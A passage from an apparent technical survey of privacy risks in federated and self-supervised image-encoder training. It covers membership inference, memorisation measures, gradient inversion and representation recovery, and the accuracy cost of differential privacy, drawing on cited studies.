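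The target encoders were ResNet18 networks trained with MoCo for 1,600 epochs on 10,000 images. Half of the test images were members, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. On CIFAR-10, the attack was 91.4% accurate when the attacker knew the target's architecture, training method and type of data, and 86.2% accurate when it knew none of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it was 96.5% and 88.7% accurate, respectively. Comparing the average similarity with a threshold was 82% to 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the average contains most of the information about membership.

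Liu, Qu and colleagues also adapted four attacks designed for classifiers, which did much worse, with accuracies between 47% and 55%. A fifth attack, adapted from text models, compares patches of an image and reached 65% to 69%, probably because patches act as rough views. The similarity attack was more accurate when the training set was smaller, which is a concern for clients with little data. Stopping training early reduced the attack's accuracy but also made the encoder less useful.

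Liu, Qu and colleagues also tried the attack on CLIP, OpenAI's encoder trained on 400 million captioned images, and reported accuracies of 66% to 75%. They didn't have CLIP's training set, so they used ordinary web photographs as likely members and made non-members by joining two photographs into one image. The result is weak evidence that CLIP memorised its training images, because two crops of a joined image may show different photographs, and their representations would then differ even if CLIP had memorised nothing.

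Masked autoencoders are vulnerable to a related attack, even though they don't train by comparing two views. PartCrop, from Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025), compares parts of an image with the whole, and the attacker doesn't need to know whether the encoder was trained with a contrastive or masked method. Switching to a decomposable loss makes private training easier but doesn't remove the leak by itself.

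### Contrastive and supervised models

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks of Contrastive Learning*, He and Zhang (2021) concluded that contrastive models leak membership less than supervised ones. On CIFAR-100, their best-known attack was 93.1% accurate against a supervised model and 62.5% accurate against a contrastive model with the same architecture. The supervised model was also far more overfitted, with accuracy 68 points higher on training images than on new ones, compared with 25 points for the contrastive model. Their explanation is that contrastive training shows the encoder a different altered version of an image each time, so it memorises less of the original.

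However, He and Zhang attacked a classifier on top of the encoder, using only its predictions and confidence. Liu, Qu and colleagues tried this type of attack on their own encoders and got 55.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.4% from comparing views. He and Zhang also trained each encoder on other images for 100 epochs, then on the members' images for only 100 epochs. Their comparison supports a claim about classifiers built on contrastive encoders, but the encoders themselves may leak much more.

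The order was reversed for attribute inference, where the contrastive encoder leaked more than the supervised network. He and Zhang trained models on photographs of faces and tried to infer a person's race from the representation. Accuracy was 70.1% for a contrastive encoder and 42.2% for a supervised network trained to recognise gender. Always guessing the most common race would give 42.1%. A contrastive encoder keeps more of the image because it has no particular task, whereas a supervised network can discard whatever its task doesn't need. This leak affects any encoded record, even one from outside the training set, so it matters most in methods such as FedCA that share representations of single records.

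### The length of a representation

A newer attack uses only one view of each image, so it takes one query instead of ten, and the attacker doesn't have to train a network. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, noticed that one of their encoders gave training images shorter vectors, on average, than new images. It isn't obvious why, since the contrastive loss compares only directions. The attacker measures the vector lengths of some known members and non-members and fits a normal distribution to each group. The attacker then labels a candidate as a member if its length is more probable under the members' distribution.

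Sun and colleagues trained each encoder on 20,000 images for 2,000 epochs, using three successive versions of MoCo. Version 2 uses stronger image augmentations and a larger projector than version 1. Version 3 takes its negatives from the current batch and adds another small network. The attacker had 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, and was tested on another 8,000 of each. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50 encoders.

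| Training images | Attack | MoCo v1 | MoCo v2 | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Vector length | 49.6% | 72.3% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similarity of views | 49.4% | 60.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Vector length | 49.6% | 76.5% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similarity of views | 51.2% | 62.7% | 94.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Vector length | 50.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Similarity of views | 50.7% | 58.3% | 96.5% |

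Sun and colleagues conclude that better encoders leak more. They measured quality by how well the encoder's representations classified test images by nearest neighbour. Quality and leakage both rose from the first version to the third, and also when a larger network replaced a smaller one.

But the link between feature quality and leakage is looser than the paper's title suggests. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, going from version 2 to version 3 left quality almost unchanged (52.3% and 52.1%), while the accuracy of the similarity attack rose from 59.2% to 74.7%. With a small vision transformer, going from version 1 to version 2 raised quality from 41.6% to 50.9%, yet every attack stayed close to random guessing. The training method seems to affect leakage in ways that quality doesn't capture, so it may be possible to get good features with less leakage.

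The results for MoCo v1 are also hard to reconcile with those of Liu, Qu and colleagues, whose similarity attack reached about 90% accuracy on that version. In the later tests, the same attack did no better than guessing, including on ResNet-18. The later encoders were trained on twice as many images, which should lower the attack's accuracy, but probably not to 50%. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference. Leakage evidently depends on training details that neither paper isolates, so neither set of figures gives a reliable estimate for a new encoder.

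Sun and colleagues also attacked two encoders released by the MoCo team, reaching accuracies of up to 77.9% on version 2 and 67.4% on version 3. The members came from ImageNet, a large set of web photographs, but the non-members came from CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, so an attacker could score well by telling the two datasets apart.

### An attack by a fellow client

Chen and colleagues seem to have run the only direct test of membership inference on federated contrastive learning. Their attacker was one of the clients. A client is well placed for such attacks because it already knows that its own records are members. The clients trained with MoCo and held dissimilar data. The attacking client only studied the encoder it received in the passive attacks, but also manipulated records or weights in the active ones.

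The main passive attack follows *EncoderMI*. The client makes several views of a candidate image, takes the three highest similarities between them and gives these to a classifier. After many rounds of training, it had these results:

| Data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.2% | 91.1% | 96.4% |
| SVHN | 90.5% | 90.1% | 92.4% |

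Precision is the share of "member" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of members that the attack finds.

A second passive attack treats the outputs of the encoder's layers as class probabilities and uses the three highest. On CIFAR-10, the highest value at the final output averaged 68.1% for training images and 18.1% for new ones. Early layers showed little difference. A third attack combines the similarity of views, the training loss and the highest probability. Its accuracy with the best of three simple classifiers was 91.2% on CIFAR-10, 95.1% on CIFAR-100 and 86.4% on SVHN.

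In one active attack, carried out after training, the client uses gradient ascent to increase the loss on a candidate image and measures how quickly it rises. The loss rises more slowly for training images, and the attack was more than 80% accurate with the best threshold. However, an attacker wouldn't know that threshold in advance, and the step size also has to suit the degree of overfitting.

In the other active attack, the client changes its copy of the encoder to raise the loss on the candidate image, then uploads the result. If another client holds that image, its training will push the loss back down, and the attacker will see a larger drop when the server returns the averaged encoder. Chen and colleagues show loss curves for this attack but do not report its accuracy. Honest clients might notice nothing unusual, but the server might, since an update that raises the loss on real data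 could look different from the others.

These accuracies probably overstate the danger to a typical federation. Chen and colleagues pre-trained the shared model for 500 rounds before the federated rounds began, "to expedite overfitting". If those rounds used the members' images, most of the memorisation may have happened before the clients trained together. At the 100-round mark, the attacks other than the combined one were only about 60% accurate. Chen and colleagues also don't give the number of clients, which should matter a great deal because one client's weights make up about half of the average with two clients but only about a hundredth with 100.

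The experiment understates the risk in one respect because it leaves out the server, which could run the same passive attacks on a single client's encoder before averaging. A successful attack would also reveal which hospital held the record.

### Accuracy and false alarms

Most of these studies report average accuracy on a test in which half the candidates are members. This says little about how many members an attacker can identify with confidence. If π is the share of candidates that are members, $t$ the share of members that the attack finds and $f$ the share of non-members it wrongly flags, then the share of "member" verdicts that are correct is

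$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Chen and colleagues don't report the false-positive rate $f$, but for balanced tests it follows from the precision and recall. On CIFAR-10 it is about 11%. If an attacker checked 100,000 photographs, of which 1,000 were in the training data, the attack would correctly flag 943 of those 1,000 and wrongly flag about 10,700 others. Only about 8% of the flagged photographs would be from the training data.

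The same attack is much more dangerous when the attacker already suspects that a particular person is in the data. If an employer thinks there is an even chance that an employee's scan was in a clinic's data, a "member" verdict raises that probability to about 90%. Average accuracy is therefore relevant for checking one suspected person, but misleading for searching a large collection.

Sun and colleagues also report the share of members each attack identifies when it may wrongly flag at most 0.1% of non-members. On CIFAR-100 with MoCo v3, the vector-length attack was 96.8% accurate but identified only 1.8% of members under this limit. (The paper gives no unit for these rates, but they are evidently percentages, because attacks that do no better than guessing score about 0.1.) If the lengths for members and non-members followed normal distributions with equal spread, an attack with this accuracy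 would identify about 73% of members. The limit allows only eight of the 8,000 non-members to be flagged. A few non-members must therefore have had lengths as typical of members as those of almost any training image.

A stricter threshold may not make the attack's positive verdicts more reliable. If one candidate in 100 is a member, about 15% of the candidates flagged by the strict version would be members, compared with about 23% for the ordinary version, assuming that the ordinary version's errors are evenly split between members and non-members.

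Ranking attacks by accuracy can also mislead. In the same test, an older attack that compares each image with 2,000 reference images was less accurate, at 91.5%, but found 2.4% of members under the strict limit. That attack also had the highest rate in any of these tests, 5.9% on Tiny-ImageNet. By this measure, the attacks confidently identified few training images, even from encoders trained for 2,000 epochs.

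### Training with and without a record

False alarms are partly unavoidable when an attacker sees only one encoder. A photograph of a clear sky looks much the same however one crops it, so any encoder will give its views similar representations. To separate such easy images from memorised ones, Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, compare encoders trained with and without the image. Their memorisation score for a record $x$ is

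$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\big[d(g(x'),g(x''))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\big]$$

where $f$ is an encoder trained on a dataset containing $x$, $g$ is one trained on the same data without $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ are random views of $x$, and $d$ is the distance between representations. The score is high if including the record in training brings its views much closer together. Wang and colleagues scale it to lie between −1 and 1.

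Training a new encoder for every record would take far too much computation, so Wang and colleagues trained two encoders on CIFAR-10, with 40,000 training images in common and 5,000 unique to each. With a masked autoencoder, the 5,000 images used to train only $f$ had an average memorisation score of 0.31, and the shared images scored about zero. Images used to train neither encoder should also have scored zero, but they averaged 0.10. Some of the measured memorisation may therefore have another cause, such as chance differences between the encoders.

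On CIFAR-10, contrastive and other view-comparing methods had scores of 0.33 to 0.34, slightly higher than the masked autoencoder. Unusual images had the highest scores, much as outliers have the largest effect on a correlation matrix. In a hospital, a scan of a rare condition is likely to be both the most exposed record and the most sensitive.

Memorisation scores kept rising with longer training, even after the loss and downstream accuracy levelled off at a few hundred epochs. A client could therefore stop earlier and reduce memorisation with little loss of accuracy. In *EncoderMI*, by contrast, early stopping reduced leakage but also lowered accuracy. The two results are compatible if the *EncoderMI* encoders were still improving when training stopped.

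Wang and colleagues argue that memorisation helps an encoder to generalise. When they removed the most memorised images from the training set, accuracy on several downstream tasks fell more than when they removed the same number at random. On ImageNet, removing 20,000 memorised images lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 66.5%, while removing 20,000 random ones lowered it to 67.6%. This shows that the memorised images are useful, but the reason may be that unusual images add variety, which an encoder could learn from without memorising anything specific to them.

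Wang and colleagues also trained masked autoencoders with DP-SGD. The average score fell from 0.31 without noise to 0.18 at ε = 20 and 0.11 at ε = 8. The score at ε = 8 was about the level of the images that neither encoder had seen in the run without noise. The drop may partly reflect poorer features, since downstream accuracy also fell by more than half at ε = 8.

### Guessing an object from its background

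Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training data. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, tested whether an encoder also reveals the record's content. They tried to infer the object in a training image from a crop that contained only background, such as a patch of water.

Meehan and colleagues tested whether encoders memorise training images by trying to guess the object in an image from a crop of its background. A correct guess doesn't prove memorisation, because some objects often appear with the same background, such as ducks with water. They therefore divided ImageNet into two training sets and a public set, and trained one encoder on each training set. For each image tested, they encoded the background crop, found the public images with the most similar representations and took their most common label as the guess. They did this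 with the encoder that trained on the image and again with the one that didn't. The image counts as memorised if only the first guess is right.

For VICReg, a method without explicit negatives, more than 15% of the training images met this condition after 1,000 epochs. The reverse, where only the encoder that had never seen the image was right, happened for under 5%. Meehan and colleagues treat this second share as the rate expected by chance and conclude that the encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training set. Among the 1% of images whose neighbours' labels agreed most, the guess was right almost 95% of the time. An attacker can therefore tell which guesses to trust, though some of the correct ones will come from ordinary associations, such as that between water and ducks.

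The encoder could reveal more about a photograph than its label. For some photographs of badgers, the retrieved images showed the correct species, European or American, although ImageNet labels both the same.

The study compares training settings by the gap in accuracy between the two encoders on the 20% most confident guesses. For VICReg, this gap grew from under 10 points at 250 epochs to over 30 at 1,000, but stayed about the same for training sets of 100,000 to 500,000 images. A standard check for overfitting, the difference in linear-probe accuracy between training and test images, barely reflected this growth. A federation that relies on this check may therefore not notice memorisation.

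The dependence on epochs matters for federated learning because clients train for many epochs. In the experiments with FedSC and FedX, clients trained on each record 1,000 times under full participation. Averaging with other clients should weaken the effect of any one record, but no one seems to have run either memorisation test on a federated encoder.

The training method mattered as much as the length of training. The gap was 8.0 points for BYOL, 10.0 for SimCLR, 14.5 for DINO (which, like BYOL, uses no negatives) and over 30 for both Barlow Twins and VICReg, compared with 8.9 for a supervised network. SimCLR and Barlow Twins gave almost equally useful features despite the large difference in memorisation. Changing one weight in VICReg's loss reduced memorisation considerably and hardly lowered accuracy, and the recommended setting was close to the worst for memorisation. BYOL looks attractive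 because it has the smallest gap and its loss is decomposable without batch normalisation.

The choice of test affects such rankings, however. Wang and colleagues applied both tests to three methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Memorisation score from views | Images memorised in the background test | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 0.307 | 27.4% | 67.4% |
| DINO | 0.334 | 25.5% | 76.1% |
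| VICReg | 0.334 | 25.2% | 76.5% |

The masked autoencoder has the lowest score in one test and the highest in the other. Wang and colleagues suspect that the background test favours it because masked training teaches the encoder to infer hidden parts of an image from the visible ones. Neither test alone can show which method is safest.

*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for the background test by estimating ordinary associations without training a second encoder, which makes it possible to test released models. It also reports that open-source models typically memorise less, on average, than similar models trained on a subset of the same data. This is reassuring for large training sets but less so for a federation of a few hospitals. *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and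 Chaudhuri, 2024) reports the same kind of memorisation in models trained on images with captions.

The attacker in the background test needs part of the original image, which limits the practical threat. Most of the measurements also use the output of the projector, which developers normally discard. The gap was considerably smaller with the encoder's output, although Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from it. Discarding the projector after training gives less protection in federated learning if clients upload it during training, as they do in the method of Fang and colleagues, because the server then has the part of the network that showed the most memorisation in this test.

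## Reconstructing records from updates and shared features

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have the record. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover records from what a client sends, which may be an encoder update, a representation or a correlation matrix. The server is best placed to try this because it also knows the weights each client started from.

### Matching a gradient

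The standard attack on updates is gradient inversion. The server can compute the gradient that any image would produce. It starts from an image of random noise, computes that image's gradient, and adjusts the pixels to bring the gradient closer to the one the client sent. After thousands of adjustments, the noise may have turned into the client's image. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the goal as

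$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x'} \|\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x') - g\|^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient the client sent and $x'$ is the attacker's guess. Many attacks also penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, because natural images are mostly smooth.

A single record in a single training step is easy to recover because the attacker has far more equations than unknowns. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with 4.9 million weights trained on handwritten digits. Each weight's gradient supplies one equation, and an image has only 784 unknown pixels.

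In a fully connected layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs directly from the gradients, without a search. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 2 and 3, and the loss changes by 0.5 per unit change in the neuron's output. The gradients for its two weights are 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the gradient for its bias is 0.5. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the inputs, 2 and 3. If the neuron is in the network's first layer, these inputs are pixel values.

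### Batches, local steps and sums

If the batch also contains a second record, with inputs 4 and 1 and the same rate of 0.5, the weight gradients add up to 3 and 2 and the bias gradients to 1. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient then gives 3 and 2, the average of the two records. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) show the same blending with photographs in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*.

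Gradient matching can still separate the records in principle because it uses every layer, but the search becomes harder. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of pixel values. The proof assumes the search has a single smooth minimum, which isn't true for real networks, but the experiments show the same trend.

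Researchers usually measure reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). At 20 dB, the typical pixel error is 10% of the range from black to white, and at 10 dB it is 32%. Fan and colleagues consider images below 10 dB uninformative and find that most images above 15 dB show recognisable content.

Images of the same class have similar gradients, which makes them harder to tell apart. When Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images, reconstruction quality fell from 22.0 dB with four different classes to 14.0 dB with one. However, Fan and colleagues found clients with a single class slightly easier to attack than clients with five (18.8 dB against 17.7 dB), so it isn't clear whether splitting data by class helps or hurts privacy.

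Local training also makes reconstruction harder, because a client that takes several steps computes each gradient at different weights and sends only the total. To match that total, the server has to simulate the whole local training run without knowing which images were in which batch. Secure aggregation then sums the updates of different clients. In Fan and colleagues' tests, their attack stopped working once the sum included three clients' updates, which covered 576 images.

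These difficulties don't prove that the information is missing. Fan and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed because they searched poorly, as the equations for the digit network outnumber the pixels even in a batch of 128. The margin is smaller for large images. A ResNet18 gradient supplies about 11 million equations, and a full-size colour photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, so the pixel values outnumber the equations in batches of more than about 73 photographs. The attacker then has to rely on knowledge of what photographs look like. A failed attack on a small batch of small images is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on hundreds of large scans.

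### Tests with realistic training

Early attacks also relied on information that clients need not share. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, examined the attack from *Inverting Gradients* (2020), which had produced recognisable images from single gradients. Its code gave the server the image labels and the batch's means and variances at every normalisation layer. When they withheld the normalisation statistics, the attack could no longer recognisably reconstruct even one full-size photograph, though it still partly worked on 16 small images.

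In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) tested nine attacks on clients that trained for at least one full local epoch. In the easier setting, each of 100 clients held about 500 small images and used batches of ten. The attack from *Inverting Gradients* produced a few vaguely recognisable images there, but only blocks of colour when each client had ten times as much data. One gradient-matching attack succeeded against clients with about 50 images each and a network with a single hidden layer, but that network reached only 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so few developers would choose it. Zhu, Huang and Xie judged most reconstructions by eye, which makes the partial successes hard to compare with other results.

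Some attacks search only among the images that a pretrained generator can produce. These gave clear pictures in the same tests, but that is not evidence of a leak. Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise and still got plausible images, as long as they supplied the correct label, because the generator produced a typical member of the class. Such attacks also need training data similar to the client's, as *GUIDE* (2025) points out, and a server may not have any.

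Fan and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion with their attack, FedLeak, which matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values. They attacked clients that each had 200 images of lung and colon tissue and took about 12 steps per local epoch. Three volunteers judged 20.4% of the reconstructions to show much the same content as the originals, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack. The clients' learning rate was only 0.0001, so their weights probably moved little during the epoch and the update stayed close to a single large-batch gradient. Clients that train with higher learning rates may be harder to attack.

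A 2026 attack by Zhu, Yang and colleagues, described in *Cracking Federated Privacy*, recovers single images much more accurately. It matches the direction of the gradient first and then its size. The team kept the best of five attempts per image. The next table compares their results with those from clients with larger batches and longer training.

| Test | Images | What the client's update covers | PSNR |
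|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | One image, one step | 47.7 dB |
| Zhu, Yang and colleagues | Faces, full size | One image, one step | 20.6 dB |
| Fan and colleagues | Tissue, full size | 16 images, one step | 18.4 dB |
| Fan and colleagues | Tissue, full size | About 200 images, 12 steps | 13.6 dB |
| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | One to five epochs, settings known to the server | 11.5–15.2 dB |
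| Guo and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | One to five epochs, treated as one gradient | 10.5–11.6 dB |

The rows come from different networks and attacks, and those choices strongly affect the results. Fan and colleagues, who developed FedLeak, reported 18.4 dB on batches of 16, but Zhu, Yang and colleagues got only 12.8 dB on a single tissue image when they ran it in their own framework. Their network started from random weights, whereas Fan and colleagues mostly used pretrained ones. One evaluation of an attack is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in other settings.

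Still, reconstruction quality consistently fell in the tests as the update covered more images and steps. Zhu, Yang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest for devices that process little data per round, and doubt that their attack would work in large systems with long local training. A phone that trains on a handful of photographs is much more exposed than a hospital that takes 50 steps with batches of 512.

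Weak noise can also stop these attacks. Fan and colleagues combined DP-SGD with a second defence and found that their reconstructions lost all recognisable content at ε = 100, while Zhu, Yang and colleagues could still see facial features at ε = 1,000. Differential privacy formally guarantees almost nothing at either value, so a client that adds only enough noise to prevent reconstruction may still be highly vulnerable to membership inference.

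Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, which keeps a fixed angle between the true gradient and the shared one. The noise disrupted several known attacks. But an attacker who knows the angle can rule out any candidate record whose gradient doesn't form that angle with the shared one, so the method has no finite ε.

### Servers that alter the model

A dishonest server can avoid the search. In the Robbing the Fed attack, it inserts a fully connected layer in front of the network and gives each neuron a different brightness threshold. If one neuron responds to images brighter than 0.4 and the next to images brighter than 0.5, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the contribution of images between those thresholds. If only one image falls in that range, the division from the earlier example recovers it exactly.

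With 1,000 thresholds, Guo and colleagues recovered at least 60 of 64 images at every batch size they tried, up to 64. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) isolates records in a similar way and, for classification tasks, perfectly reconstructs batches of up to 4,096. Local training gives little protection here, since Zhu, Huang and Xie still obtained good images after five local epochs.

Clients can detect an extra layer by checking the model they receive. In Zhu, Huang and Xie's tests, the layer also kept a ResNet18 from learning, which would eventually make clients suspicious. But one round is enough for the attack, so clients need to check before they train.

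### No labels and two random views

Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised training, where attackers usually recover the labels first from the gradient of the last layer. For a single image, the gradient for each class output is the predicted probability, minus one for the correct class, so only the correct class has a negative value. Even *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which attacks vision transformers when clients train only small added matrices, assumes that the attacker has the labels.

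Self-supervised training has no labels for an attacker to recover, and the attacker doesn't need any to compute the loss. The random views change the attack more than the missing labels do. In SimCLR, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, a batch of $N$ records gives $2N$ views, and each view's loss has all the other views in its denominator. The attacker can treat every view as a separate unknown image and search for all $2N$ together, without guessing how the client cropped and recoloured each record. This doubles the number of unknowns and recovers altered crops instead of originals, but a recoloured crop of a face can still identify someone.

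In supervised learning, a record is easiest to reconstruct when it is the only one in the batch, but with SimCLR the gradient from such a batch reveals nothing about the image. The denominator of the loss contains only the positive pair, so the fraction is exactly 1, and both the loss and its gradient are zero for any image. The smallest SimCLR batch that leaks anything has two records, which give four views. BYOL and the spectral loss give a nonzero gradient even for a single record.

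Longer training makes the views a serious obstacle to reconstruction, because the client draws new ones in every epoch. With two views per image, a hospital that trains on 5,000 scans for five local epochs uses 50,000 different views in one update, and a phone that trains on 100 photographs for the same number of epochs uses 1,000. If the phone puts all 100 photographs in one batch, it takes five steps, which is within the range where Fan and colleagues had some success on labelled data.

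No published experiment seems to have tested gradient inversion on a loss that compares two views of an unlabelled image. The closest experiment uses CLIP, which contrasts images with text. *MIP* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed CLIP's training images from the gradients of small added layers or learned text prompts. The method predicts a label for each image to speed up the search, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do without labels.

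The brightness attack may transfer more easily to self-supervised learning, because it uses neither labels nor gradient matching. A layer placed in front of the encoder would sort the views by brightness just as it sorts labelled images, though this too is untested.

### Representations inside the gradient

Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, argue that gradients leak records mainly through the representations embedded in them. For a fully connected layer with weights $W$ and a batch of $B$ records,

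$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B} e_i\, r_i^\top$$

where $r_i$ is the representation of record $i$ that enters the layer, and $e_i$ contains the rates at which the record's loss changes with the layer's outputs. Every row of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the batch's representations. In a classifier, each row of the last layer belongs to one class and mostly contains the representations of that class. If a client has only a few classes, they hardly mix.

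Sun, Li and colleagues estimated each class's average representation from a client's update and compared it with the true average. Each client had 20 CIFAR-10 images from each of two classes. With one local epoch and batches of 32, the correlation was 0.98 to 0.99 in all three fully connected layers. After ten epochs it was 0.70 to 0.82. When clients instead held a random mix of classes, it was 0.18 to 0.48.

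They then ran an early gradient-matching attack on different parts of the gradient. The attack failed with the convolutional layers alone, but with the estimated representations it worked as well as with the full gradient, judging by eye. This supports their claim for small networks with several fully connected layers. The failure doesn't show that convolutional layers are safe, because a better search might succeed.

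Self-supervised training has no class rows, but the same formula applies to the projector, whose first layer takes the encoder's representation as input. If clients upload the projector after one step on 50 records, or 100 views, every row of that layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the 100 representations. If representations have 512 dimensions, this confines the rows to a subspace of at most 100 dimensions. A batch of 512 records has 1,024 views, whose representations can span all 512 dimensions and leave the rows unrestricted.

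An attacker needs more than the span to recover the individual representations. *GUIDE* describes an attack called CPA that treats the gradient as a mixture of signals, like a recording of several people talking at once, and separates it into signals that are as independent as possible. CPA then turns each recovered representation into an image.

### From a representation to an image

This last step is feature inversion. The attacker searches for an image $x'$ whose representation is close to the target $z$:

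$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x'} \|f(x') - z\|^2 + \lambda\,\omega(x')$$

where $\omega$ penalises unnatural images and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Alternatively, the attacker can run the encoder on public images, train a second network to turn the representations back into those images, and apply it to $z$.

The result is approximate because 512 numbers can't determine the 150,000 pixel values of an arbitrary photograph. Contrastive training also teaches the encoder to ignore exact position and colour, since these differ between views. The attacker can hope to recover what two crops of the photograph have in common, which may include a person's face or a visible tumour.

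Tests in federated learning have given mixed results. Sun, Li and colleagues succeeded on a small network, as described above. Zhu, Huang and Xie applied CPA with feature inversion to an untrained VGG16, a large image network, and called the resulting images "a complete failure". Their clients had trained for several steps, so the attack may have failed at separating the representations, in which case the experiment did not fairly test inversion.

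In FedCA, the server receives the encoder and a separate representation of each record, so an attacker does not have to separate the contributions of different records. Adding noise to the encoder updates would not protect these representations. An attacker with a candidate photograph can encode it and look for a close match among the representations, without inverting any of them.

### Recovering representations from a correlation matrix

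A correlation matrix is also a sum of outer products, but here both factors are the representation. Take a client with one record, one view and the representation $z$ = (0.6, 0.8). Its matrix is

$$zz^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

The representation's two coordinates have magnitudes 0.6 and 0.8, the square roots of the diagonal entries, and they share a sign because the off-diagonal entry is positive. The representation is therefore (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, −0.8), and the server can invert both and keep the more plausible image. FedSC averages over five views, but a well-trained encoder gives them nearly the same representation, so the matrix's leading eigenvector would be close to that representation.

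With two records, say (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), the matrix is

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.68 & 0.24 & 0\\ 0.24 & 0.32 & 0\\ 0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue shows that both representations lie in the plane of the first two coordinates. If the server knows that they have length one, it can also recover them up to sign, because no other pair of unit vectors gives this matrix. If the representations were perpendicular, the server could not do this, because any perpendicular pair of unit vectors in the plane would give the same matrix.

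With three or more records, knowing the lengths is no longer enough. The matrix still gives the span, but many sets of vectors within it produce the same average. An attacker might narrow them down with the independence criterion from CPA, or by requiring each vector to invert to a natural image.

The span of a client's representations is enough on its own to test whether a candidate record is in the client's data. Suppose a client has 20 records with one view each. Their representations lie within a 20-dimensional subspace of the 512-dimensional space, whereas a random unit vector has on average only 4% of its squared length there. The gap will be smaller for real images because they share many features. With five views per record, 103 or more records can span the whole space, and the test then stops working in this simple form.

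For 5,000 records, the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, too few to determine the 2.56 million numbers in the representations. For a typical record, it reveals little more than the average to which the record contributed. But an attacker who knows the other 4,999 records and their views can subtract their contributions, leaving $zz^\top$ for the last one. An outlier can be visible even without that knowledge. If one X-ray's representation is perpendicular to those of 4,999 cat images, that representation is an eigenvector of the matrix with eigenvalue 1/5,000, which ordinary computer arithmetic easily resolves.

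Small clients that send exact statistics reveal almost as much as clients in FedCA. In the skin-condition experiment with DCCO, some clients held a single photograph. DCCO also shares the average representation, which for one view of one photograph is the representation itself, including its sign. Noise would hide it but would also overwhelm the statistics of such small clients, so they need secure aggregation with enough other clients in the sum to hide each one's contribution.

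## Accuracy of encoders trained with data-level protection

A per-record privacy guarantee for encoder updates reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends mostly on the size of the dataset and the encoder's initial weights. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training from random weights keeps less than half of the benefit it gives without the guarantee, even at ε = 10. Methods that start from an encoder trained on public images lose far less accuracy, but most of their accuracy comes from the public images. Nearly all of these experiments use one centralized dataset, as if a single large client were training alone.

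### Clipping the gradient of the whole batch

*Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DP-CLIP, which applies whole-batch clipping to CLIP's contrastive loss. The protected unit is one image with its caption. The next table gives classification accuracies in per cent.

| Privacy level | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before private training | 88.3 | 24.9 | 27.6 |
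| ε = 0.25 | 93.2 | 87.2 | 77.6 |
| ε = 1 | 94.7 | 90.3 | 88.6 |
| ε = 10 | 95.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Training without noise | 95.1 | 93.8 | – |

Noise at ε = 1 lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on SVHN. But training started from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP encoders, which already classified 88.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly. The captions were also based on class names, so the private images had labels. On traffic signs, private training clearly taught the model something new, although it could build on CLIP's general visual features. With a tenth of the traffic-sign images and ε = 0.1, accuracy was 28.3%, hardly better than before training.

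Huang and colleagues also analyse a simplified version with linear encoders and a linear loss. They prove that the error due to noise shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$ for $n$ records, ignoring logarithmic factors. A client with a hundredth of the data would therefore need an ε a hundred times larger to get the same error. The proof assumes that the initial encoder is close to the best one, which in practice means pretraining it without noise.

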